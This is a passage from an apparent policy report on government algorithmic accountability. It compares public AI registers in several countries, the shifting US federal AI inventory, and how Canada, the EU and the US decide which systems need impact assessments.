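Detailed records can also harm the people they are meant to protect. Mara's file contains her wages, her employer and a score suggesting that her claim might be wrong. Another agency might want to use it for a different purpose. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, warn that organisations may collect far more data than they need, to make sure they have enough. This conflicts with common data protection principles, which limit organisations to collecting the data they need for specific purposes and keeping it only as long as they need it.

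Keeping too little data also causes problems. Chappidi and colleagues mention a British police facial recognition system in which deleting images of unrecognised people protected their privacy but made it harder to assess the system's fairness. The European Union's 2026 amendments address part of this conflict by allowing deployers of high-risk systems to exceptionally process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Deployers must restrict access, document why other data would not do, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

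Deleting a record would also break the chain of linked hashes, so the agency can store Mara's data separately. It combines each record with a secret random number, hashes the two together, and puts only the resulting code into the chain. Later it can delete the data and the random number, keep the code, and still check the rest of the chain. If the hash didn't include the random number, someone could hash every plausible wage and see which code matched.

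### How record-keeping changes the work

Chappidi and colleagues use "accountability capture" for the way organisations reshape their work to produce the records that accountability requires, and for the side effects of doing so. They build on Philip Agre, who argued in 1993 that organisations must reorganise an activity before computers can track it, by dividing it into units that a computer can record and getting people to work in those units. A form that offered caseworkers "undeclared income" but not "back pay" would lead them to misdescribe Mara's case, and the agency might then count her as evidence of a problem she did not have.

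The researchers surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. 87% said their organisation recorded information about its system automatically, and 47% said it still kept some records by hand. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 considered the change positive. One said colleagues had become more serious about documenting what was relevant.

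But 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One reported that people had made mass changes to data to meet their targets, then reversed the changes after the audit. A log that stored each edit as a new linked record would preserve both the changes and their reversal, but it could not stop someone from entering a convenient figure. Nearly half of respondents (47%) said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and some described employees as depressed or less focused as a result.

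The researchers recruited respondents through an online platform, from sectors such as commerce and finance, and most had five years' experience or less. The percentages therefore don't measure how often government caseworkers evade record-keeping, but they give agencies reason to expect some evasion, especially if managers use the records to judge individuals.

The risk is greatest for records of human oversight. If managers rank caseworkers by speed, or by how rarely they depart from the software's advice, caseworkers are safest clicking "accept" and writing a standard reason. The log would then appear to show that they had considered the advice carefully and agreed with it. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that limit how such records are used to monitor workers, and regular checks that the recorded categories still describe the work properly. An agency could, for instance, let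 auditors see each caseworker's decisions but give line managers only the totals for the office.

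## Public registers of government AI systems

A claimant or journalist who doesn't know that a model scored a case like Mara's has no reason to ask for the model's logs. Governments publish registers, which US agencies call inventories, so that outsiders can find out which systems exist and what they do. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) traces the first registers to Amsterdam and Helsinki in September 2020 and cites a count of 69 active repositories worldwide by 2024.

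Few governments require agencies to report their AI uses. Of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey, three required agencies to contribute to a repository of AI uses, and another ten had a repository but made contributions optional, according to *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026).

### How an entry gets into a register

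The British government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021 and made it compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) also covers agencies outside the departments if they serve the public or routinely deal with it. Councils and police forces may report their tools voluntarily.

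A team first checks whether the rule covers its tool. It does if the tool interacts directly with the public or has a "significant influence" on decisions that affect people, which includes sorting or scoring cases for an official. The use matters more than the software. A department that scans old papers for an archive need not report its text-recognition program, but one that uses the same program to read application forms probably must, because the software might misread some people's handwriting and harm their chances. The rule does not cover civil servants' use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise their own meetings. It would not have covered West Midlands Police's use of Copilot either, because it does not extend to police forces.

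The duty starts when a tool reaches the pilot stage. The tool's team fills in a template and, according to the government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2021), emails it to a central team, which publishes it on the government website. When the tool's team retires the tool, they send an updated record marked "Retired".

To decide what to leave out, officials imagine that someone has requested the full record under the Freedom of Information Act. They may omit whatever they could lawfully withhold, but under the policy they should give a vaguer description where they can and write the reason in any field they leave out entirely. They publish nothing only when the tool's existence is secret. Under the policy, agencies should also avoid using commercial confidentiality too broadly and, when inviting bids, tell suppliers how much openness to expect.

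In the Netherlands, each public body first lists its own algorithms, as a minister explained to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament. It then sorts them into high-risk AI systems, "impactful" algorithms and others, and drafts, checks and publishes the descriptions. The national standard has sections on general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. An agency must state whether the system is self-learning, but there is no separate field for its training data. Each entry on the Algorithm Register shows its category, any impact assessments, whether the system is in use and the date of the last change to the text.

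The Dutch register also accepts simple software, such as a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate choose which new care providers to look at first. The British standard covers tools that use "complex algorithms", so a British department could argue more easily than a Dutch agency that a calculation like Robodebt's was too simple to report.

Peljto and colleagues point out that the body using a system usually writes its own register entry, and no outsider has to verify it. If the Dutch tax authority had filled in an entry in 2017, the people who wrongly told the regulator that nationality played no part in selection might have repeated that claim in it. The Dutch government has since asked its central audit service to test how complete and accurate the entries are.

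### Four national registers compared

| Register | Entries | Coverage | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1,507 in mid-2026 | National, regional and local bodies | No statutory duty; ministries have set themselves deadlines |
| United Kingdom | 133 in mid-2026 | Central departments and agencies that deal with the public | Compulsory under government policy |
| Canada | 409 in November 2025 | 42 federal institutions | A government commitment to openness |
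| United States | 3,611 in the 2025 inventory | Federal agencies | Required by an act of Congress and White House instructions |

The number of entries is a poor guide to how much AI a government uses or how open it is about that use. Britain's register leaves out most internal tools, while about 86% of the systems in Canada's are for government employees. About 91% of the Dutch systems were in operation, but agencies were still developing around 44% of the Canadian systems and 45% of the American ones. Agencies also differ in how they divide software into entries. According to a finance ministry letter to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch tax administration had dealt with 39 of its 84 impactful algorithms by mid-2025 and combined some of them, producing 35 entries.

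The Dutch register has grown quickly without a law. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 and 1,450 on 5 June 2026. Amsterdam had published 69. But roughly 140 of the 342 municipalities, including Maastricht and Zwolle, had no entries, though at least some of them very likely use algorithms worth describing. More than half of the descriptions concerned "other" algorithms, and only 41 high-risk AI systems.

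Parliament had asked whether registration should become a legal duty. In Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the responsible minister replied that it was too early, because ministries had promised to register their high-risk systems by the end of that year and better auditing standards were on the way. Voluntary deadlines have allowed some important agencies to register their systems late. For example, the benefits office, which pays the childcare benefit, planned to finish its entries only in 2026.

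The British government promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish a record for every relevant tool it had identified in its main departments by March of that year. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that it met this target, with 125 records published. This figure does not show how many tools the departments failed to identify. According to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), the next step was to extend the scheme to more public bodies.

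A law requiring a register doesn't guarantee complete or accurate entries. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed 20 agencies' AI inventories in an earlier round and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them.

Articles 49 and 71 of the EU's AI Act provide for an EU-wide database of high-risk systems, in which providers and the public authorities that use such systems must register. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section closed to the public, although a wrong decision in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty. Peljto and colleagues found no working public database in February 2026.

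The coverage of the EU database will also depend on the Act's definition of AI. Peljto and colleagues note that the European Commission's guidelines give logistic regression as an example of a method outside that definition. The child protection score in Allegheny County uses logistic regression, so a European agency with a similar tool might not have to register it.

### What registers around the world leave out

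Das and Guha collected 8,368 records on AI in 72 countries from national registers and international repositories. They reduced the different forms to 23 comparable fields, such as a system's name, its data and its legal basis, and checked which fields each register had and how often agencies filled them in. The same system can appear in more than one source, so there are fewer systems than records.

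Every register gave the system's name and the organisation responsible, and most gave a description, the type of technology and the stage of development. Few had fields that would help someone who wanted to challenge a decision:

| Field | Registers that had it |
|---|---|
| Way to appeal | United States |
| Risks | Netherlands, United States |
| Legal basis | France, Netherlands |
| Evaluation by outsiders | France, United States |

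The US inventory had the broadest form, with 21 of the 23 fields, and the lowest average completion rate, at 54.9%. Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore reached 100%, but Argentina's form had only five of the fields and Singapore's had eight. If every field applied to every system, US entries would average about 11 or 12 completed fields, more than twice as many as Argentina's. Comparing completion rates alone therefore favours governments that ask agencies for very little information. The gaps in the US inventory still matter because the fields that agencies often left empty included the one on appeals.

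Das and Guha also compared national registers with international repositories covering the same countries. The Netherlands had 1,507 entries in its own register and 168 in Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection, but the researchers could confirm only nine systems in both. For the United Kingdom they confirmed six, from lists of 133 and 135. They surely missed some matches because names and languages differ, but the overlap is still too small to treat either list as complete.

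### How new releases of the US inventory replace the old ones

A register can also become less informative while it grows. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares three annual releases of the inventory, which grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. The title refers to a palimpsest, a manuscript scraped clean and written over that still shows traces of the older text.

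The researchers first had to work out which entries described the same system, because the inventory has no identifiers that stay the same from year to year. The 2024 file had no identifiers, and 704 entries in the 2025 file lacked one. The team matched identical titles, used software to propose pairs with similar names and descriptions, and reviewed the most likely pairs by hand. They found 1,332 uses that appeared in both 2024 and 2025, but only 150 they could follow through all three years. An entry without a match might describe a new system or an old one under a new name.

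New releases changed what the public could learn in three ways. The first, called redrawing, means changing the questions. Agencies had 10 fields to fill in for 2023 and 62 for 2024, then 36 for 2025 after a new administration issued new instructions. The 2025 form dropped a question about whether a system could act without direct human involvement and another about its documentation. In 2024, agencies had reported complete documentation for only 17.2% of entries. The new form also moved common commercial products to a separate file, where each agency reports only the tasks it uses them for. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but they did not have to describe the data or oversight involved in any particular use.

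Some of the changes to the register helped readers. In 2023, agencies described their techniques in their own words, and only 44.4% of entries named one. In 2025, agencies chose from a fixed list, and 99.3% of entries named a technique, though a label such as "computer vision" is less informative to an expert than the name of a particular method.

Under the second mechanism, gating, the number of questions an agency must answer depends on how it classifies its own system. In 2025, agencies had to answer questions about monitoring, operator training and appeals only for deployed systems they had classed as "high-impact", broadly those with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Of the 272 matched uses that agencies had placed in the equivalent top categories in 2024, 228 kept a top classification and 44, about one in six, lost it.

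| Classification in 2025 | Uses | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 228 | No |
| Presumed high-impact, but judged not to be | 16 | Yes |
| Not high-impact | 28 | No |

The rules required no explanation for the 28 uses whose classification changed most, and agencies gave none for 18 of them. Where the rules required a reason, many agencies gave a standard one. The Department of Justice used the same sentence, which restated the official definition, for all 32 of its entries in the middle category. Reclassifying a system may be correct, and the inventory does not prove that agencies did it to avoid questions. But some results are odd. Two parts of the Justice Department listed PATTERN, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, but the Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

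The third mechanism is overwriting, in which a new answer replaces an old one without any note of the change. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score in detail and listed race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status among the inputs. In 2025 it left those fields blank. The Justice Department filled in many answers it had previously omitted. Across four questions that agencies had to answer in both years, one department supplied 89% of the new answers and another accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. Apparent changes in federal AI may therefore reflect changes in how one office filled in its answers.

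Some rewritten answers concerned people's ability to object. The Department of Homeland Security's Hurricane Score tool could influence how strict the requirements on a person would be. In its 2024 inventory entry for the tool, the department named false positives and bias as problems and indicated that there was an established process for contesting an outcome. By 2025, it had removed bias from the entry and claimed that the law precluded any appeal. The department retired the tool in a July 2026 update. Someone who read only the 2025 inventory would not have known that the department had previously described an appeal process.

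### Canada's 409 systems and Germany's voluntary platforms

Canada published its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 entries. The register has fields for each system's purpose, users, status, capabilities, data sources, results and supplier, and for whether it draws on government collections of personal information. About a quarter of the entries did not specify the data, and few indicated how staff learn to use the system or what they do when it is wrong.

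Border officers use a name-matching tool to flag travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The register entry describes the matching and ranking but hardly mentions how officers review flags. A traveller stopped because of a similar name could learn from the entry that the tool exists, but not whether officers may ignore a flag.

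Other systems may be missing. Only 42 organisations appear in the register, although the Canadian government has more than 200 departments and agencies. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a widely criticised tool that immigration officials have used to process visas and permits. The government may have left it out, listed it under another name or decided that it didn't count as AI. In each case, a visa applicant searching for Chinook by name would find nothing.

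Germany has no national register. Peljto and colleagues audited its two main platforms from the outside, using a checklist based on Lorenz's 2025 proposal for a national register. One platform, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), covers public administration. It listed 46 systems in use when it opened in January 2025 and 115 by May 2026, along with others that were planned or retired. The other, Plattform Lernende Systeme, listed 1,305 projects and mainly promotes research and business.

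Both platforms gave reasonably good basic descriptions of systems but poor information about risk. The Marktplatz has fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty, without explanation, for every system the researchers analysed. Neither platform lets readers comment on or question individual entries. The researchers found no systems from the Federal Criminal Police, despite credible reports that German police use AI. They could not see how officials check entries internally, so they marked such points "no access" rather than as failures.

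### The dispute over what registers achieve

Das and colleagues conclude that Canada's register risks offering "visibility without contestability". The same criticism applies to other registers. To contest a decision, a person needs to know that a system affected their own case, what it did with their data and who can change the result. A general register entry rarely provides any of this information. Even if a register had included the Dutch childcare model and the authority had admitted that it used nationality, a parent who read the entry might still not have known which document was missing from their file.

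People who handle complaints professionally can also struggle with register entries. de Troya and colleagues showed ombudsman staff and civil society groups the entry for the Dutch welfare tool described earlier. The entry confirmed that a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment existed, but only with the word "Yes". Participants could not tell who had carried out the assessments, when, or whether they applied to the current version of the tool. They also could not tell how the city would handle a complaint. One ombudsman researcher said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

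The city let the researchers read the human rights assessment. When asked how it measured the tool's errors, the city had answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached". An outsider who saw only "Yes" might have assumed that somebody had tested the tool's accuracy. The study had only eight participants, including city staff, so it can't show how common such problems are.

Other critics object to the choice of systems that governments list. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, whose work Peljto and colleagues discuss, found that the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontroversial municipal uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. They warn of "ethics theater", in which a polished register creates a false impression of oversight.

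Defenders reply that a register can help claimants indirectly. A journalist can use it to find out which documents to request, or an ombudsman to find out which department to question, and each can then act for many claimants. *Designing transparency for government AI* argues that secrecy made several scandals worse, including Robodebt, and that officials could have reduced some of the harm by sharing information and working with the public before launch. This is only partly convincing for Robodebt, because the tribunal had already told the department in its rulings what was wrong. Still, an accurate register entry in 2015 might have exposed the averaging sooner.

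The evidence for an effect inside agencies is stronger. Esther Nieuwenhuizen, who studied Dutch registers, found that filling in an entry made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. She calls the exercise "meaningful box-ticking". Her findings also support the critics. Oversight bodies and campaigners told her the published information was of limited use to them, and only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Neither she nor the other researchers discussed here showed that agencies with registers make fewer wrong decisions.

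The critics' research supports the case for registers. Without the American inventory, nobody outside government could have counted the 44 systems that left the top category, and the Hurricane Score entry at least disclosed the claim that people had no right of appeal. But a register cannot create that right, and it is most useful to people who can already demand more information. It is therefore a weak substitute for telling claimants directly when a system has influenced their case.

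### Proposals for better registers

The studies agree on many of the remedies, most of which concern preserving the register's history. Das and colleagues want every American government use of AI to have a permanent public identifier, which it would keep if an agency renamed it, split it or moved it to another office. Old answers would stay visible next to new ones, and each release would come with a list of the questions that officials had added, removed or reworded.

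Lorenz's German proposal goes further and gives each piece of information two dates, one for when it became true and one for when the agency recorded it. If an agency lowered a risk threshold in March but updated its entry only in June, a reader could see that the public description had been wrong for three months. With a single "last changed" date, the reader might conclude that the threshold had changed in June.

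Das and colleagues also propose that an agency explain every move into or out of the top category. The agency would give the old and new classification, the office responsible and the evidence, and state whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed. In the American case, agencies would have had to give reasons for the 28 uses that left the category, which they were not obliged to explain.

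Blank fields also need explanations, because an empty box in the US inventory might mean that an agency ignored a compulsory question, that an update is pending or that a law forbids disclosure. Das and colleagues would label each case separately, much as Britain already tells departments to write a reason in an exempt field. For human oversight, they want agencies to go beyond saying that an official is involved and state when a person reviews the output, what evidence and training that person has, how much time they get and whether they can reject the output.

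The half-empty American forms suggest that longer forms are less likely to be completed. Das and Guha therefore recommend a small compulsory core, such as an identifier, the responsible organisation, the stage of development and the date of the last update. Further modules would cover data, human involvement, risks, evaluation and appeals. A town that uses software to sort photographs of potholes could stop after the core, while a benefits agency would complete the rest. Someone outside the agency must be able to check which modules apply, or the approach would recreate the American problem of gating.

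The proposals differ on when registration should start. Lorenz would list only systems that are or have been in use, so that readers don't have to sort through projects that may never launch. Other researchers want systems registered before deployment, because citizens can influence a plan more easily than a finished system. Labelling each entry by stage and letting readers filter for systems in use would largely address Lorenz's concern.

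Canada's second register is due by the end of 2026 and will replace the first, which the government calls a "minimum viable product". If the new version doesn't carry over identifiers and keep the old entries, readers will have to compare the two by hand to find out which of the first register's 409 systems the government has retired, renamed or stopped listing.

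## Which uses must be assessed and who decides

An agency's classification of a system affects the public register and also determines whether anyone must carry out an impact assessment, a structured study of how the system may affect people, before the agency uses it. Canada, the EU and the United States require assessments for different kinds of systems. In all three, someone who wants to use or sell the system usually makes the first decision about whether it needs one.

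### Canada: any part in an administrative decision

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that makes or supports administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five conditions, all of which a system must meet:

- A federal department uses it.
- The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
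- It plays a part in an administrative decision.
- It replaces or assists human judgement.
- It is in production, so its output affects real people.

A system plays a part in a decision if an officer sees its score, summary or recommendation during the process, even if the system does not make the final decision.

Canada's directive isn't limited to AI. It covers software that applies simple rules if officials wrote those rules using their own judgement, but not software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, or automates a calculation. Robodebt might have fallen within a similar directive, although it probably fell outside the OECD's definition of AI. Its software replaced compliance officers who had looked into each mismatch, and no law required the department to average people's income. The department could have argued, however, that averaging was only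 a calculation.

About 97 institutions have to follow the directive. The Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the Canada Child Benefit, does not, because of the law that established it. A Canadian version of the Dutch childcare model could therefore fall outside the directive if the tax agency ran it.

A department that cannot meet a requirement must get approval from two of its own senior officials and then ask a government-wide review board for an exception. It does not have to request an exception if it concludes that its system is out of scope. The guide recommends consulting the department's lawyers in doubtful cases, and the Treasury Board Secretariat offers advice.

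### The EU: a list with an exemption

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. For benefits, it covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it.

Under Article 6(3), a listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

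- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A listed system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their finances, reliability or behaviour.

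The provider classifies a system based on its intended purpose, so if a town buys its software, the supplier makes this decision. If the town then uses an exempt system for a high-risk purpose, the Act treats the town as the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in the EU database. The European Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty, but the European Union kept it in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Under the same regulation, providers registering a system no longer have to summarise their grounds for claiming the exemption or list the member states where the system is available.

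A journalist will still be able to see which condition a supplier relied on, such as the one for preparatory tasks, but not why. The entry also won't show whether the system is on sale in the journalist's country. Public authorities have to register their use of a system only if it is high-risk, so their own entries won't provide the missing information. The change has little practical effect yet, because the classification rules don't apply until 2 December 2027.

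### The United States: a principal basis for a decision

The American test comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, rights, safety or access to services.

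The memorandum presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision. They include deciding on benefits, identifying criminal suspects and assessing the risk posed by visa applicants. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. An official who thinks that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time. OMB sees the explanation only if it asks for it.

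M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, as M-24-10 was titled, set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety. According to the consultancy ML Strategies (2025), the new memorandum merged the earlier risk levels into a single category. M-25-21 kept much of the older structure, including waivers, which the Federation of American Scientists lists among the features of M-24-10. But its minimum practices omit M-24-10's requirement that agencies notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them.

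### One fraud tool under three tests

Suppose a welfare agency receives 40,000 benefit claims a month. A machine-learning model compares them with past fraud cases and ranks them, and investigators examine the top 1,000. Payments continue in the meantime, and an investigator decides what to do about each claim.

In Canada, this tool is in scope if a covered department runs it. The guide's examples include scoring a client and estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent. The guide also counts opening an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision.

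The answer under EU law is less certain, because Annex III doesn't mention fraud checks on benefits. A supplier could argue that its tool only selects files and doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility. But Annex III is probably better read as covering the tool, since the checks are meant to establish whether people are entitled to the money and whether the authority should reclaim it. Annex III also expressly excludes financial fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring but makes no such exception for benefits. If the tool is on the list, the supplier can hardly claim the exemption for preparatory tasks, because ranking people by their likelihood of fraud is profiling.

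The US memorandum lists detecting fraud against government services among its presumed categories. The ranking is clearly the main reason investigators open one claim and not another. An agency could still argue that opening a file has no significant effect on the claimant. That is plausible if investigators only compare the claim with records the agency already holds, but much less so if they demand five years of bank statements within ten days.

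Small changes to the example can produce different answers:

| Version of the tool | Canada | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning model ranks claims, investigators decide | In scope | Probably high-risk | Presumed high-impact, but the agency can rebut this |
| Officials write the ranking rules by hand | In scope if the rules reflect their judgement | Probably outside the Act | Outside the memorandum |
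| Small pilot on real claims | In scope | Special rules for real-world tests may apply | Exempt under certain conditions |
| The national tax agency runs the tool | Out of scope | No change | No change |

The version with hand-written rules shows a weakness in the EU and US tests. An agency could avoid both by replacing its model with a list of suspicious traits written by officials. If the list added 20 points for a foreign nationality, foreign claimants would be no better off than under a model that had learned to do the same. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, would still apply, but the agency would not have to assess the tool under the AI rules.

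### What US agencies must do for high-impact AI

M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices for high-impact uses.

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for expected real-world results and plan how to reduce risks |
| Impact assessment | Complete it before use and update it periodically |
| Monitoring | Look for harm, unexpected changes in the system and changes in how staff use it |
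| Training | Train operators on the specific system |
| Human oversight | Ensure suitable oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Remedies | Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and take account of what they report |

An agency without access to a supplier's model must test it in other ways, such as by sending it queries and examining the answers.

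The impact assessment must contain:

- the purpose of the system and its expected benefit compared with the existing process
- a summary of the data and why it suits the purpose, including any information about groups that discrimination law protects
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with plans to reduce the harm
- a schedule for reassessment, and the procedure after a major change
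- the costs and any expected savings
- the comments of an independent reviewer
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

For the fraud tool, the agency would have to compare the ranking with its existing method of choosing claims. If random checks find fraud in 2% of claims and the model's top 1,000 contain 6%, the tool has a measurable benefit. The agency would also have to consider what happens to the 940 people it investigates whose claims are not fraudulent.

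The independent reviewer works for the same agency but must not have helped develop the system. The official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments but doesn't have to follow them. The memorandum doesn't require the agency to publish the assessment.

### Waivers, pilots and the April 2026 deadline

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system. The officer must first find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that compliance would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must confirm each year that the waiver is still valid.

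Pilots are exempt if they are limited in size and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. The agency must still let people opt in and out where possible and apply the minimum practices where practicable. In Canada, by contrast, a pilot is in scope as soon as its output contributes to decisions about real clients.

As far as the law allows, agencies must publish a summary of every waiver and every determination that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, with the reasons. An agency with neither must say so publicly.

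Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the minimum practices. Since then, they have had to safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply, unless a waiver or the pilot exemption applies. The rules for high-impact AI do not bind the intelligence agencies, and the memorandum as a whole does not cover AI in national security systems.

### Compliance at the Internal Revenue Service

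The clearest evidence on compliance since the deadline concerns the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Its internal manual, IRS (2026), adds steps that M-25-21 does not require. A senior official, generally from the unit responsible for the AI use, decides whether the use is high-impact. If the official rejects the presumption that a use in a listed category is high-impact, a team of specialists from several units reviews that decision and an internal board makes the final one. Only the chief AI officer of the Treasury, the IRS's parent department, can grant a waiver.

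In September 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, a watchdog for the IRS, published a report on how the agency manages AI risks. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the IRS had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. The inspectors also looked at how the agency documented its data checks in five cases, and found that one had documents describing the testing procedures and the other four had no testing documentation, according to *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026).

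IRS managers told the inspectors that they had checked the data, and acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk. But the inspectors found that the managers had not prioritized documenting the checks. The checks may well have taken place, but without records, neither the official accepting the risk nor an outside inspector can judge them. Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is across the agency.

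The IRS agreed to complete impact assessments of its existing high-impact systems by November 2026, about seven months after the deadline. Under M-25-21, it should have stopped using any that did not comply, but Bracken does not mention that it suspended any. The memorandum sets no fine for missing the deadline, so enforcement depends largely on whether OMB or the agency's own leadership insists on a shutdown, which could seriously disrupt a tax agency's work during filing season.

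Some uses are harder to check because the public cannot see them. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO 2026) lists 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025. The agency left 65 of them out of its public inventory because they were too sensitive or were exempt as research. The remaining 61 match the number of IRS entries that the news site FedScoop counted in the Treasury's public inventory. GAO (2026) also found that AI tools used to help build criminal tax cases were missing from the IRS's inventory. Officials can't classify a tool if they don't know that it exists.

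### Whether agencies should classify their own systems

The best argument for self-classification is that the agency knows what happens after the software produces its output. A central reviewer who reads "ranks claims for review" can't tell whether a high rank leads to a quiet check of records or a suspended payment. An outsider would have needed to know the office's routines to discover that an "advisory" score from the Dutch childcare model stopped payments. Self-classification also gives investigators a named official to question if the classification proves wrong.

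The number of systems is a less persuasive argument against central review. If a central reviewer spent four hours on each of the 3,611 entries in the 2025 US inventory, the work would take about 14,400 hours, or about seven people working 40 hours a week for a year. Even several times that would be a modest expense for the federal government. Finding reviewers who understand both tax audits and hospital software would be harder.

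The argument against self-classification is that teams have an incentive to decide their tools are not high-impact, because they then avoid an assessment, a testing plan and possibly an appeals process. The chief AI officer who can overrule them also has a duty to promote AI adoption. These incentives may explain why some of the 44 uses left the top category in the 2025 US inventory.

The same problem arose outside AI rules with Robodebt, where the department that wanted the scheme also assured the Cabinet that no new legislation was needed. A compulsory assessment would have helped little if the same officials could have decided that the scheme didn't need one.

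Central classification would reduce this conflict of interest, but a central office would still depend on what the agency tells it. Australian officials, for example, misled the Ombudsman, who was independent of them.

On paper, the EU has a stronger outside check. A national market surveillance authority that suspects a provider of wrongly claiming the exemption can evaluate the system and order the provider to comply. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The authority can demand the full reasoning behind a claim, but it must first pick out the suspicious entries, and the shorter registration form gives it less information for doing so.

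A sensible compromise would be for the agency to classify its systems first and for an independent body to check a random sample of those it placed outside the rules. M-25-21 does not require such sampling. Reviewing only the high-impact systems would miss the most important mistakes, which are high-impact systems wrongly classified as not high-impact. If agencies had classified 1,000 uses as not high-impact and 50 of those decisions were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain about five of the mistakes on average, enough to show that there was a problem and roughly how large it was. The reviewers would need access to the staff who use each system and the power to change its classification.

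Clearer tests would also help, because they leave the agency less to decide. Under a "principal basis" test, an agency can dispute how much weight an official gave to a score, which is difficult to prove either way. Canada's test largely avoids this dispute because it covers any tool that contributes to an administrative decision. It therefore covers more harmless tools, but Canada adjusts the duties to a risk score, so a department with a low-risk tool has less to gain from claiming to be out of scope. However, departments answer the scoring questions themselves and have a reason to keep their risk scores low.

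## How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment scores a system

A Canadian department that wants software to make or support administrative decisions must complete an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). The answers produce a risk score, which places the system on one of four levels. At the lower two levels, the software may decide cases by itself. At the upper two, a human must make the final decision, and the system needs approval from higher up in government.

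### From AI Now's proposal to the 2025 amendments

The AI Now Institute, then a research centre at New York University, published a model for algorithmic impact assessments in April 2018. It drew partly on environmental impact assessments, which examine projects such as dams and roads before construction. AI Now wanted public agencies to evaluate their own automated systems, publish the results, invite public comment and give outside researchers access. People affected by a system would be able to challenge a poor assessment.

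Canada had already begun drafting its own rules, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in October 2017, and it launched them on 4 March 2019, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. New systems have had to comply since April 2020. The directive shares self-assessment, publication and outside review with AI Now's proposal, but it has no general period for public comment.

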